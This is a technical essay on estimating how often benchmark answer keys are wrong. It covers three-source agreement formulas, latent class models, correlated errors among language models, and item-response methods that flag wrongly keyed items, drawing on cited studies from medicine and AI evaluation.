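| Pattern | Items | Probability that the key is right | Expected key errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 7,192 | 99.99% | 1 |
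| Key and A agree, B differs | 1,288 | 98.5% | 19 |
| Key and B agree, A differs | 828 | 96.5% | 29 |
| A and B agree, key differs | 508 | 9.3% | 461 |
| All three differ | 184 | 51.1% | 90 |

The expected errors add up to 600, or 6% of the items. If the algorithm starts from the majority answer and splits the items without a majority equally among the three sources, its first estimates of their accuracy are 93.7%, 90.5% and 85.9%. One round of updating changes these to 93.9%, 90.1% and 85.1%, and further rounds bring them to the true values.

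With three sources there is also a direct formula. Two sources agree if both are right or if both choose the same wrong option, so

agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(K − 1).

A change of scale simplifies this. Let c = (Kp − 1)/(K − 1), which is 0 for a source that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Substituting p = (1 + (K − 1)c)/K into the formula gives

agreement = (1 + (K − 1)c₁c₂)/K.

Rescaling the agreement rate in the same way as the accuracies then leaves a simple product:

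r = (K × agreement − 1)/(K − 1) = c₁c₂.

Three sources have three agreement rates, which determine the three values of c. In the example, the agreement rates and their rescaled values are:

| Pair | Agreement | r |
|---|---|---|
| Key and A | 84.8% | 0.7973 |
| Key and B | 80.2% | 0.7360 |
| A and B | 77.0% | 0.6933 |

Multiplying the two values that involve the key and dividing by the third cancels the models' accuracies and leaves the square of the key's c:

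0.7973 × 0.7360/0.6933 = 0.8464.

The square root is 0.92. We take the positive root because the key is better than guessing. Dividing 0.7973 and 0.7360 by 0.92 gives 0.867 for Model A and 0.80 for Model B. Converting back with p = (1 + 3c)/4 gives accuracies of 94% for the key, 90% for Model A and 85% for Model B.

The estimate of e is sensitive to small changes in these rates. If A and B agreed on 78% of items instead of 77%, the estimate would rise from 6.0% to 6.7%. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, chance alone often moves an agreement rate by a percentage point. Mistakes shared by the two models would also raise the estimate.

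For yes/no items, Corrada-Emmanuel objects to a version of this formula published by Platanios and colleagues because it assumes that the rate at which two sources are both wrong is the product of their error rates. Corrada-Emmanuel shows that this is generally false if the sources err at different rates on "yes" and "no" items, even when they err independently on each kind. Suppose the true answer is "yes" for half the items, and two models each err independently on 10% of these and 20% of the "no" items. Both are wrong on 2.5% of all items, whereas the product of their error rates is 2.25%. Their agreement rate is therefore half a point higher than the formula predicts. This difference is modest, but it is enough to affect an estimate of a small e, so it is safer to use separate sensitivities and specificities for such items.

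### Why three sources cannot change the order

The direct formula has an awkward consequence for rankings. Write r(key, A) for the rescaled agreement between the key and Model A. The estimates for the two models are

c(A) = r(key, A)/c(key) and c(B) = r(key, B)/c(key).

Both have the same denominator, so

c(A)/c(B) = r(key, A)/r(key, B).

A model's agreement with the key is its score, so the model with the higher score always gets the higher estimated accuracy, however often A and B agree with each other. In the example, the correction raises A from 84.8% to 90% and B from 80.2% to 85%, which leaves A ahead, as it was before.

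A three-source analysis would therefore still rank the worse model first in the earlier example with 60 faulty reference answers, where that model led by 85.7% to 85.2% because it repeated half of the key's mistakes.

Adding more models can change the order, because each model's estimate then depends on its agreement with the whole panel as well as with the key. Suppose a third model has a true accuracy of 88% and errs independently of the two models in that example. It agrees with the better one on 79.3% of items and with the worse one on 75.8%. The better model's 3.6-point lead here outweighs the worse model's half-point lead in agreement with the key. Choosing the values of c whose products best fit all six rescaled agreement rates by least squares would therefore put the better model first.

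The same idea works for a panel of any size. A key and ten models have 55 agreement rates, which is plenty to estimate 11 accuracies. Spectral methods, which Corrada-Emmanuel traces to Parisi and colleagues, arrange such pairwise statistics in a square table. If errors are independent, each entry off the diagonal is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The table's leading eigenvector, the list of numbers that best reproduces this pattern, then gives the accuracies up to a common scale.

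If the assumptions held exactly, however, the score against the key would already rank the models correctly given enough items, so a larger panel could correct only the effects of chance. A panel can correct a systematic distortion, such as a model copying the key's mistakes, only if most panel members do not share it. If most members had the same misconception, they would outvote the key even where it was correct.

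Error rates that differ between kinds of answer can also change the models' order, and three sources are then enough to correct it. For example, half the proofs in a benchmark might be flawed, and the key might miss 20% of the flawed proofs but never reject a sound one. If model X recognises 95% of the flawed proofs and 85% of the sound ones, and model Y recognises 80% and 96%, their true accuracies are 90% and 88%. Scored against the key, however, X gets 81% and Y gets 82%, because X loses marks for finding flaws that the key missed. The statistical model with seven unknowns estimates the key's sensitivity and specificity separately and would put X first.

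Error rates that differ between subjects have a similar effect. In the next example, each item has four options, the two subjects have the same number of items, and all errors are independent within each subject.

| | History | Chemistry | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, true accuracy | 98% | 80% | 89% |
| Model X, true accuracy | 82% | 96% | 89% |
| Model Y, true accuracy | 93% | 83% | 88% |
| Model X, score | 80.5% | 77.1% | 78.8% |
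| Model Y, score | 91.2% | 67.5% | 79.4% |

The scores put the models in the right order within each subject but not overall, because X does best in the subject with the worse key. Estimating the accuracies separately by subject and then averaging them would put X ahead, but each estimate would use fewer items and be less precise.

### Results on real data

The closest test of these methods on AI models comes from studies of classifiers, which sort items into fixed categories. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) estimated the performance of several classifiers at once from 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items, on tasks including predicting hospital admissions and detecting toxic comments. Their method, SSME, resembles Dawid-Skene but uses the probability each classifier gives to each category instead of only its final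 choice. The labelled items help determine which group of items corresponds to which category.

SSME's accuracy estimates were off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 for the closest competitor. Across all performance measures, its error was 5.1 times smaller than when using the 20 labels alone. For accuracy, the error was 5.6 times smaller with 20 labels but only 1.6 times smaller with 100, so unlabelled items help most when labels are very scarce. For classifiers built from language models, the error was on average 2.3 times smaller than with labels alone, a more modest gain.

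Dawid-Skene, one of the competing methods, estimated accuracy for hospital admission so poorly that Shanmugam and colleagues left its estimates off their chart to keep the scale readable. They note that it is implausible to assume that classifiers built for the same task make independent errors. Most published benchmark results lack the probabilities that SSME needs.

Asking a single model the same question repeatedly is unlikely to provide many extra independent sources. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tested this with 52,500 judgments, in which seven models each judged 250 responses against reference answers, ten times under each of three prompts. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of the data, ten judgments of the same response carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones because they were so alike.

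A latent class model that treated the ten judgments as independent gave misleading estimates of the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong responses that an AI model accepts. Its 95% intervals excluded the rate computed from human labels in all 42 combinations of AI model, prompt and dataset. A revised latent class model lets the chance of acceptance vary between responses, following a beta distribution, and estimates how strongly repeated judgments resemble each other. On the balanced data, its intervals for the false acceptance rate and for the share of correct responses contained the true value 90% of the time. Because it has an extra parameter, the revised model generally needs at least five judgments per response, whereas the simpler one needs three.

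The quantity J from the two-source example predicted almost perfectly how well the revised model separated correct responses from wrong ones. When J was small, labelling some of the responses improved the estimate of how many were correct but not the classification of individual responses. For a benchmark, this suggests that weak models add little to a panel, no matter how often they answer.

Full confusion matrices are also hard to estimate from small datasets. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) combined five AI judges' ratings of news summaries and compared the resulting ranking with that of human experts. With all 1,600 summaries, Dawid-Skene reached a rank correlation of 0.555 (1 is a perfect match), and a plain average of the ratings reached 0.521. With 50 summaries, Dawid-Skene fell to 0.529, hardly better than the average at 0.526. Ahn's own method uses item response theory (a family of models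 from educational testing) to describe each judge with fewer numbers. It reached 0.556 with all the summaries and 0.550 with 50. These results are for rating scales, but they support using one accuracy per source when a benchmark has only a few hundred items.

### Ranking models without an answer key

If agreement among models is informative, it may be enough to rank them without a key. *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early method that takes three models at a time. It scores each pair of models by how closely their answers match the third model's, and drops a model that scores lower than its counterpart in both of its comparisons. For multiple-choice answers, the dropped model is also the one the three-source formula ranks last, because the model with the lowest estimated c is always the one outside the pair that agrees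 most often.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also worked out when the method is certain to succeed. If two models are right on 90% and 85% of items, they must both be right on at least 75%. If no two models ever give the same wrong answer, these two will agree with each other more than either agrees with any model whose accuracy is below 75%. If models can share wrong answers on up to 5% of items, the threshold falls to 70%. The method can still work above the threshold, but it isn't guaranteed to.

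In an experiment with 40 language models that summarised 3,000 news articles, the more thorough version of the method reached an overlap of 0.889 with the ranking from reference summaries, where 1 means identical. Using the most common phrases from all the summaries as a substitute reference gave 0.805. But the triplet method did very poorly in simulated multiple-choice tests with few options. On a yes/no question all wrong answers are the same, so weak models agree with one another, which raises their rankings.

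Later work replaced elimination with a statistical model. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, have AI judges compare two models' responses at a time. Each model i has a quality sᵢ, and each judge k has a discrimination γₖ, which measures how strongly its preferences depend on quality. The probability that judge k prefers model i to model j is

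1/(1 + exp(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

A judge with γ near zero chooses almost at random and has little influence on the ranking. In simulations, a version that gave every judge the same γ became more misleading as data accumulated, because its confidence intervals narrowed around biased estimates.

Xu and colleagues used ten AI judges on data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' replies. GPT-4 ranked third, behind two Claude models, when the judges were weighted equally, and first when the estimated weights were used. The estimated weights also raised the rank correlation with human preferences from 0.970 to 0.996. The new order at the top is far from certain, though, because GPT-4's estimated quality was 0.728 and Claude-v1's was 0.725, with uncertainty intervals that almost coincide.

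In another experiment, with six weaker judges and two stronger ones, weighting raised the rank correlation from 0.832 to 0.921. That comparison favours weighting, because the reference ranking came from the same weighted method applied to the full data from 45 models and 18 judges. Xu and colleagues also caution that γ measures discrimination relative to the ranking the method itself learned, not correctness. Bronsvoort and colleagues described the same limitation for disease.

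No published study appears to have recomputed a language-model leaderboard using a latent class model that treats the answer key as one fallible source. The closest is *SALUS* (2026), which audits benchmarks for turning plain-language questions into database queries. It combines the output of several AI agents through weak supervision, a group of methods for estimating labels from unreliable sources. Many of these methods build on Dawid and Skene's assumptions. *SALUS* estimates that 37% of the items in the public development set of BIRD, a widely used benchmark of this kind, contain errors.

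*SALUS* uses this figure to assess how far the existing ranking can be trusted. It calculates that, with so many errors, two systems whose accuracies differ by less than 5.09 percentage points are statistically indistinguishable, and the top system cannot be reliably separated from the next 20. BIRD's official ranking uses a separate, hidden test set. The development and test rankings resemble each other more than the estimated error rate would predict. This could mean that the rankings are more reliable than the estimate implies, or that both sets contain similar mistakes and reward the same systems for repeating them.

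## Checking the estimate when models share mistakes

The three-source formula gives the right error rate for a key only if the sources err independently. Take the earlier example again, in which the key is right on 94% of four-option items, Model A on 90% and Model B on 85%. With independent mistakes, A and B agree on 77% of items. Now suppose that the two models share many of their mistakes, which raises their agreement to 85%, while their accuracies and their agreement with the key stay the same. The rescaled agreement between A and B rises from 0.6933 to 0.8, and the square of the key's c becomes

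0.7973 × 0.7360/0.8 = 0.7335.

The formula then gives an error rate of 10.8% for the key instead of 6%, and accuracies of 94.8% for A and 89.5% for B.

If mistakes were independent, two models could agree on 85% of items only by being very accurate, so the formula raises its estimates of both models' accuracy. But the models agree with the key no more than before, and the formula can account for that only by lowering its estimate of the key's accuracy.

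The conclusions about individual items are even less reliable. A and B would reach 85% agreement if both were wrong on 5.4% of items and chose the same wrong option in 84% of those cases. Out of 10,000 items, they would then agree with each other and disagree with the key on 931. The key would be wrong on 501 of these, but the formula would put the number at 914.

Mistakes that a model shares with the key lower the estimate instead. If A and the key agreed on 88% of items rather than 84.8%, and the other two agreement rates stayed as in the original example, the estimated error rate would fall from 6% to 4.2%. An analyst who doesn't know which sources share mistakes therefore can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

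### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same answer on questions both got wrong. The average was 42% on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 12.7%, and 60% on the second, where it would give 33%.

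Wrong answers matched more often when two models came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. On the leaderboard with 71 models, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy went with a matching rate about 5.5 points higher, compared with 2.2 points for a shared company. The strongest models, which an analyst would most want on a panel, therefore appear to overlap the most in their wrong answers.

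Studies from 2026 found similar overlap in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model was right on 90.5% of questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

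Models can also converge on a wrong answer when a question isn't multiple choice. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, had models write and run code to solve problems in atmospheric science. They ran 16 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, three times per problem. On a problem about effective gravity, 27 of the 48 runs returned the same wrong number, and on another problem 21 runs left out the same factor. On a third, 36 runs gave wrong results, but no non-zero value appeared twice. Ran and colleagues had confirmed the reference values for all three problems, so these are real mistakes by the models. However, they chose the problems from among the hardest, so the counts don't show how often models share mistakes.

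Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted the overlap into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 sentence pairs, each with labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For k sources with an average error correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

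k/(1 + (k − 1)φ),

which here is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the pairs. If their errors were independent, these unanimous answers would be right 99.99% of the time, but they were right only 90.9% of the time. On the other 29 of the 319 pairs, the models contradicted the majority of 100 people. The panel's accuracy was 72%, compared with about 94% for independent models with the same error rates. Combining the votes with the Dawid-Skene algorithm or accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps across all the datasets Kohli tried.

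These figures make the example of A and B realistic. If A's and B's errors had a correlation of 0.391, and their answers matched 60% of the time when both were wrong, the two models would agree on about 84% of items. The formula would then estimate the key's error rate at 10.3% instead of 6%.

Part of the overlap in models' mistakes comes from items with one wrong option that attracts almost every model that doesn't know the answer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this when they compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how much overlap the items alone would produce. On a scale where 0 is that expected overlap and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar writing, as measured by a compression program, averaged 0.167, and the least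 similar pairs averaged 0.086.

This correction helps explain why models fail on the same questions, but it doesn't fix the estimate of the key's error rate. That estimate assumes conditional independence, which an attractive wrong option violates just as shared training data does.

### When the shared mistake is the right answer

Most of these studies use an answer key to decide which answers are mistakes. If the key is wrong on an item and two models answer it correctly, the study counts a shared mistake. Key errors therefore inflate the measured overlap between the models' mistakes. The reasoning is circular because that overlap then becomes a reason to distrust models that agree on an answer that differs from the key.

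The effect can be large even when the models' real mistakes are independent. In the original example, A and B give the same answer but differ from the key on 508 of 10,000 items, and all three answers differ on another 184. Someone who trusts the key would conclude that both models were wrong on 692 items and gave the same wrong answer on 508 of them, or 73%, although their real mistakes match only a third of the time.

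The inflation also grows with accuracy. For the table below, we assume that two equally accurate models make independent mistakes and that the key is wrong on 6% of four-option items.

| True accuracy of both models | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent rate of matching wrong answers | 38% | 44% | 57% | 79% |

Errors in the answer key could by themselves produce both the above-chance matching rate and the higher rate among accurate models that Kim and colleagues reported. This is an inference from arithmetic, since Kim and colleagues treated the reference answers as correct and did not measure the effect. Key errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. At 70% accuracy they would raise the rate only from 33% to 44%, and the atmospheric science problems show that models share mistakes even when the key is right.

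In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 models 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. The models tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%. Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that key errors are not the main cause of the overlap. However, the models came within a factor of about three of the reference answer on only 12% to 34% of the questions, and the table suggests that key errors matter much more for accurate models.

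In another study, examining shared mistakes revealed faults in the benchmark. No more than one of the 15 models matched the answer key on any of the ten hardest questions about Colombian law. Manrique and colleagues found that one of these questions had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". They classed another as ambiguous and a third as a matter of disputed doctrine, and two more depended on a document the models did not have.

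*The Shared Word* (2026) describes a benchmark of Dutch word puzzles in which the answer must fit three clues. Some answers marked wrong turned out to fit all three. The researchers then reviewed every answer that occurred at least six times across their experiments, added the valid ones to the key and rescored every system.

Finding the same overlap on several benchmarks is weaker confirmation than it seems, because newer benchmarks can copy the errors of older ones. Land and Bikel traced such copies to GSM8K and to MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Tieman and Markou used both among their ten benchmarks. To avoid this problem, researchers have to measure shared mistakes on items with separately verified answers, as Ran and colleagues did.

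### The dispute over dependence

Medical statisticians have long disagreed about how far to trust latent class models when tests share mistakes. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that a wrong assumption about dependence can bias the estimated error rates, and that with only a few tests, measures of fit may not distinguish a right assumption from a wrong one. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derived the latent class formulas for three yes/no tests. They judged the formulas reasonable under conditional independence but wrote that they "clearly have no basis" when that assumption fails.

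The example of A and B illustrates the critics' point. The table gives two explanations of the same answers.

| | Models share mistakes | Models err independently |
|---|---|---|
| Key's error rate | 6.0% | 10.8% |
| Model A's accuracy | 90.0% | 94.8% |
| Model B's accuracy | 85.0% | 89.5% |
| Items that both models get wrong | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Same wrong option when both are wrong | 84% | 33% |

Under either explanation, all three sources agree on 75.7% of items, only the key and A agree on 9.1%, only the key and B on 4.5%, only A and B on 9.3%, and all three differ on 1.4%. The statistical model that assumes independence therefore fits perfectly even though it estimates the key's error rate at almost twice the true rate, and collecting more items of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

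*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) takes the critics' argument further. Language models share training data, and some are trained on other models' output, so the paper allows their errors to depend on one another in any way. Under that assumption, the models' answers determine only a range for each error rate.

A method that assumes sources make mistakes independently can mislabel individual items even when it has the correct error rate for every source. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) works through a case with three AI judges, two of which are closely alike. The method chooses the wrong label because it treats the two similar judges as separate pieces of evidence.

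Defenders of latent class models respond by building the dependence into the model. One approach adds a term for each pair of tests, separately for sick and healthy people. The term is the rate at which both tests are right minus the product of their individual rates of being right. But three yes/no tests give only seven independent result frequencies, and the simple model already has seven unknowns. Adding three pairwise terms and one three-way term for each group brings the total to 15 unknowns.

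Schoneberg and colleagues hold the dependence terms fixed while they estimate the tests' accuracies, then use those accuracies to update the dependence terms. They repeat these two steps rather than estimating everything at once. In simulations, their method was about as precise as a Bayesian one, which starts from prior beliefs about the unknowns. Their method did better when the initial guesses about accuracy were wrong, and worse when the assumed dependence was wrong. Both methods thus rely on information from outside the data.

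Schoneberg and colleagues also calculated the dependence between tests in studies where the true condition was known. Two tests for toxoplasmosis in pigs had a dependence of 0.33 for positive results and 0.49 for negative ones, on a scale where 1 means that both tests err on exactly the same animals. Kohli's average for language models is 0.39 on a similar scale.

A second approach uses a random effect, a hidden trait of each patient that affects several tests at once. In medicine the trait might be the severity of the disease, and for a benchmark it might be the difficulty of an item. In the version that Keddie and colleagues used, the sensitivity of test j for patient i is

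1/(1 + exp(−(αⱼ + βⱼsᵢ))).

Here sᵢ is the patient's trait, αⱼ sets the test's typical sensitivity, and βⱼ measures how strongly the trait affects the test. If every β is zero, the tests are independent. If all the affected tests share the same β, the model needs only one extra unknown for sick patients and one for healthy patients.

Prior knowledge can also rule out some explanations. In *Comparative analysis of tuberculin and defined antigen skin tests*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested 543 buffaloes for tuberculosis with three skin tests and fitted three latent class models. All three models fitted equally well, but one gave a much higher prevalence. Kumar and colleagues rejected that model because it implied that the tests react more often in healthy animals than in infected ones. Similar reasoning rules out an answer key that is wrong on most items, but it helps little in choosing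 between error rates of 6% and 10.8%.

The defenders' other remedy is to add tests, which increases the number of observations. For language models, this works only if the new models make different mistakes, and Kohli's results suggest that this is hard to achieve.

Keddie and colleagues (2023) simulated five diagnostic tests on 500 patients. Four of the tests shared mistakes on sick patients, while the fifth, modelled on laboratory culture, made its mistakes independently. The fifth test is like an answer key used alongside a panel of similar models. When the analysis ignored the dependence among the other four, its estimate of the fifth test's specificity was too low. The 95% interval for that specificity contained the true value in only 8.3% of simulations, compared with 96.9% when the analysis used the right structure. As in the example of A and B, the estimate was wrong for the source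 that did not share the others' mistakes.

Treating the culture-like test as perfect was worse still, and the intervals for the other tests' specificities never contained the true value. Keddie and colleagues conclude that assuming independence, even wrongly, is much better than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard. The advantage is small in the example of A and B, where assuming independence gives an estimate of 10.8%, which is 4.8 points from the truth, and the usual assumption of a perfect key gives an estimate 6 points from the truth.

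The second study, *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024), simulated four tests, two of which tended to make the same mistakes on sick patients. It covered 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence, accuracy and strength of dependence. A model that assumed independence overestimated the sensitivities of the two dependent tests by a median of 9.4 percentage points. The 95% intervals contained the true values only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients, that fell to about 5%, because the larger sample narrowed the intervals around the wrong values.

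### Checks to run

The first precaution is to choose a panel with one model per family and no near-duplicates. Near-duplicates can come from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no public statement connecting the two. It is safer to compare the models' wrong answers directly and drop one of any pair that matches almost every time. The threshold has to be close to 100%, because a lower one could remove accurate models. When 6% of the key is wrong, two accurate and independent models can match on 79% of their apparent mistakes, because the key marks both wrong for the same correct answers.

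Very weak models can also distort the results. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. Ali linked the little that remained to the same model and two near-duplicate pairs. Rotating the answer options exposes a preference for certain letters.

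A panel of models from different families can still share mistakes, as Kohli's panel of seven families did. In the Colombian law study, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from its own company.

After fitting the model, the analyst can compare the observed agreement for each pair of sources with the agreement the model predicts. The difference is the residual agreement. With three sources and the direct formula, every residual is zero by construction, so the check needs more than three sources.

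Large residuals show that something is wrong, but they often point to the wrong pair. In the simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues, this check found some misfit in 74.3% of data sets. It flagged the pair that shared mistakes only 12.1% of the time, but flagged the two independent tests 64.9% of the time.

One of their settings, in which every test had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, shows how this happens. Shared mistakes raised the agreement between tests 1 and 2 from 82% to 87%. Fitting the model to this higher agreement distorted its accuracy estimates. The model then predicted 86% agreement between tests 1 and 2, but only 79% between tests 3 and 4, which in fact agreed 82% of the time. The misfit therefore appeared in the pair that had no dependence. An analyst who responded by adding a dependence term for tests 3 and 4 would be correcting the wrong pair.

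Small residuals do not prove that tests are independent. Kumar and colleagues found no sign of dependence between any of their tests, although two of the tests used the swelling from the same injection. One of those two was positive in only four animals, so any dependence would have been hard to detect.

The check can also fail completely on a large panel. Suppose ten models are each right on 90% of items, the key is wrong on 6%, and shared mistakes raise the agreement between every pair of models from 81.3% to 87%. A statistical model that assumes independent mistakes can match every agreement rate exactly, including those with the key, by setting each model's accuracy to 93.2% and the key's error rate to 9.2%. Every residual is then zero, even though both estimates are wrong.

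It therefore helps to fit several dependence structures and report the results side by side. For a benchmark, these could be independence, extra agreement between models that seem related, and a random effect for item difficulty. Keddie and colleagues fitted six structures to the melioidosis data described earlier. The one that assumed independence fitted worst. The three with random effects predicted the data about equally well, but their estimates of the sensitivity of culture were 60%, 74% and 67%.

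Allowing for dependence usually reduces precision only slightly. In the simulations, adding a random effect among the sick when it was unnecessary reduced precision by no more than 2%. But the most general structure, with random effects among both the sick and the healthy, made the estimates for the culture-like test much less precise, and the fitting procedure gave unreliable results in 3% to 13% of data sets. A narrow range of estimates across structures is reassuring only if one of the structures is roughly right, because if they all omit how the models really share mistakes, their estimates can be similar but wrong.

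The most informative check uses anchors, a few items whose right answers are certain. The analyst fixes those answers in the statistical model and estimates the rest. According to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found in a follow-up study that having even a small percentage of gold-standard cases made the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed dependence between errors.

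Anchors are most useful on items where the competing explanations make the most different predictions. In the example of A and B, these are the items where both models give the same answer and the key gives a different one. The key is right on 46% of them if the models share mistakes, but on only about 2% if they err independently. If an expert checked ten of these items at random and found the key right on two or more, independence would be hard to defend, because this result would occur about 1% of the time with independent mistakes and about 98% of the time with shared ones.

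Anchors can mislead if they are all easy items, which reveal little about the mistakes that models share on hard ones. Their answers also have to be checked by someone who doesn't rely on the key or the panel's answers, since a checker with the same misconception would confirm the wrong answer. The ten items come only from cases of disagreement, so they can test the independence assumption but not estimate the key's overall error rate, which requires a random sample of all the items.

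## Finding suspect questions from the pattern of answers

Ten well-chosen items can settle whether models share mistakes, but an expert who wants to repair the key needs to know which of several thousand items to check. The response matrix can help identify them, even if it records only whether each answer was marked correct. Strong models get sound items right more often than weak ones do, but this order tends to reverse when the reference answer is wrong. Strong models then lose the mark for giving the right answer, while weak models sometimes match the key by guessing or by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

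### A curve for each item

Item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams, describes each item by a curve. The curve gives the probability that a model of a given ability gets the mark. Land and Bikel use a version with four numbers per item:

probability of a mark = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, on a scale where the panel's average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its extremes, and the discrimination, a, sets how steep the curve is around that point. The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model gets the mark, which is about 25% for guessing among four options. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely strong model gets the mark. Test designers added the ceiling to allow for careless slips by able students, so it should be close to 1 on a sound item.

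If the reference answer is wrong, an extremely strong model is almost never marked correct. The ceiling is then near 0, below the floor, so the curve slopes downwards. The table compares two invented four-option items, both with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2.

| Model's ability | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound item (floor 25%, ceiling 100%) | 26% | 34% | 62.5% | 91% | 99% |
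| Wrongly keyed item (floor 25%, ceiling 0%) | 25% | 22% | 12.5% | 3% | 0.4% |

Suppose five models with these abilities answer an item and only the weakest is marked correct. Multiplying the five probabilities gives this result a chance of about 0.008% under the first curve and 16% under the second, so it is about 2,000 times as likely if the key is wrong. But a very hard item with a correct key could produce the same marks if the four better models failed and the weakest guessed correctly, so a fair comparison has to allow for difficulty.

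### Forcing the ceiling

Land and Bikel first estimate the models' abilities, leaving out suspicious items because a wrong key would lower the estimated ability of the models that answer correctly. For each item, they calculate the correlation between the models' marks and their accuracy on the other items in the same part of the benchmark. They then estimate the abilities from the 16,300 items with a correlation above 0.2, with every ceiling fixed at 1 and every floor at the guessing rate.

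Land and Bikel then hold the abilities fixed and fit each item twice, once with its ceiling set to 1 and once with it set to 0, letting the other three numbers take whatever values fit best. Each fit has a log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the marks the models received. They subtract the log-likelihood for a ceiling of 1 from the one for a ceiling of 0 and average over the models. If the result is positive, the marks look more like those of a wrongly keyed item, and they add the item to the list of suspects. A hard item that only the best models get right stays off the list, because a curve with a high difficulty and a ceiling of 1 fits it well.

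Estimating each ceiling directly and reviewing the lowest is difficult because many of the estimates are nearly identical. Of the 19,164 items in the fit, 12,357 had an estimated ceiling above 0.999 and 151 had one below 0.001, which leaves almost nothing to rank by within either group. The estimate can also be wrong. One mislabelled item had an estimated ceiling of 0.73, which looks fairly harmless, but its marks fell as ability rose, and the forced comparison flagged it.

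The data came from 114 models and seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. In others, each item is a request with two or more responses, and the key marks the best one. The table gives the share of each method's top suspects that had a wrong reference answer, excluding items whose best answer is a matter of taste.

| Way of ranking the items | Top 100 | Top 200 |
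|---|---|---|
| Forced ceiling | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Disagreement with the key among the ten ablest models | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Low correlation with the models' other marks | 98.0% | 88.0% |
| Lowest estimated ceiling | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| Disagreement with the key among all models | 80.0% | 73.5% |

The simplest serious alternative to the forced ceiling is to count how many of the ten best models miss each question. This finds about 183 errors in its top 200, compared with 190 for the forced ceiling, so an auditor without curve-fitting software can find nearly as many errors by counting. The forced ceiling's advantage also depends on having a large panel. Its precision in the top 100 was still 97% with 57 models, but it fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. With seven, simply counting disagreements did slightly better, at 75%.

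All these percentages rest on labels from GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for the reference answer and for its main rival, then decided whether the reference was wrong. Since GPT-5.4 is a strong model, it may agree with the other strong models when all of them are mistaken. Taking it out of the panel hardly changed the ranking of items, but that cannot rule out a bias that the remaining models share. Land and Bikel also read the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 detected many errors accurately but sometimes endorsed a reference answer when "a matter of taste" would have been the better verdict.

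The confirmed errors arose in different ways. One question is how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along a parabola. The correct length is 209.1 metres, but the key became 198.7 metres when MMLU-Pro turned the original exercise into a ten-option question, and a later benchmark, JudgeBench, copied the mistake. Other errors come from the rule that produced the key. RM-Bench tests whether a model prefers style to substance by pairing a short version of a good response with a long version of a flawed one. Sometimes the short version is too short to be useful. For a request to write a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, the key ranks a sentence that restates the task above a response with working code. In the hardest part of RM-Bench's chat section, the method flagged 32% of the items.

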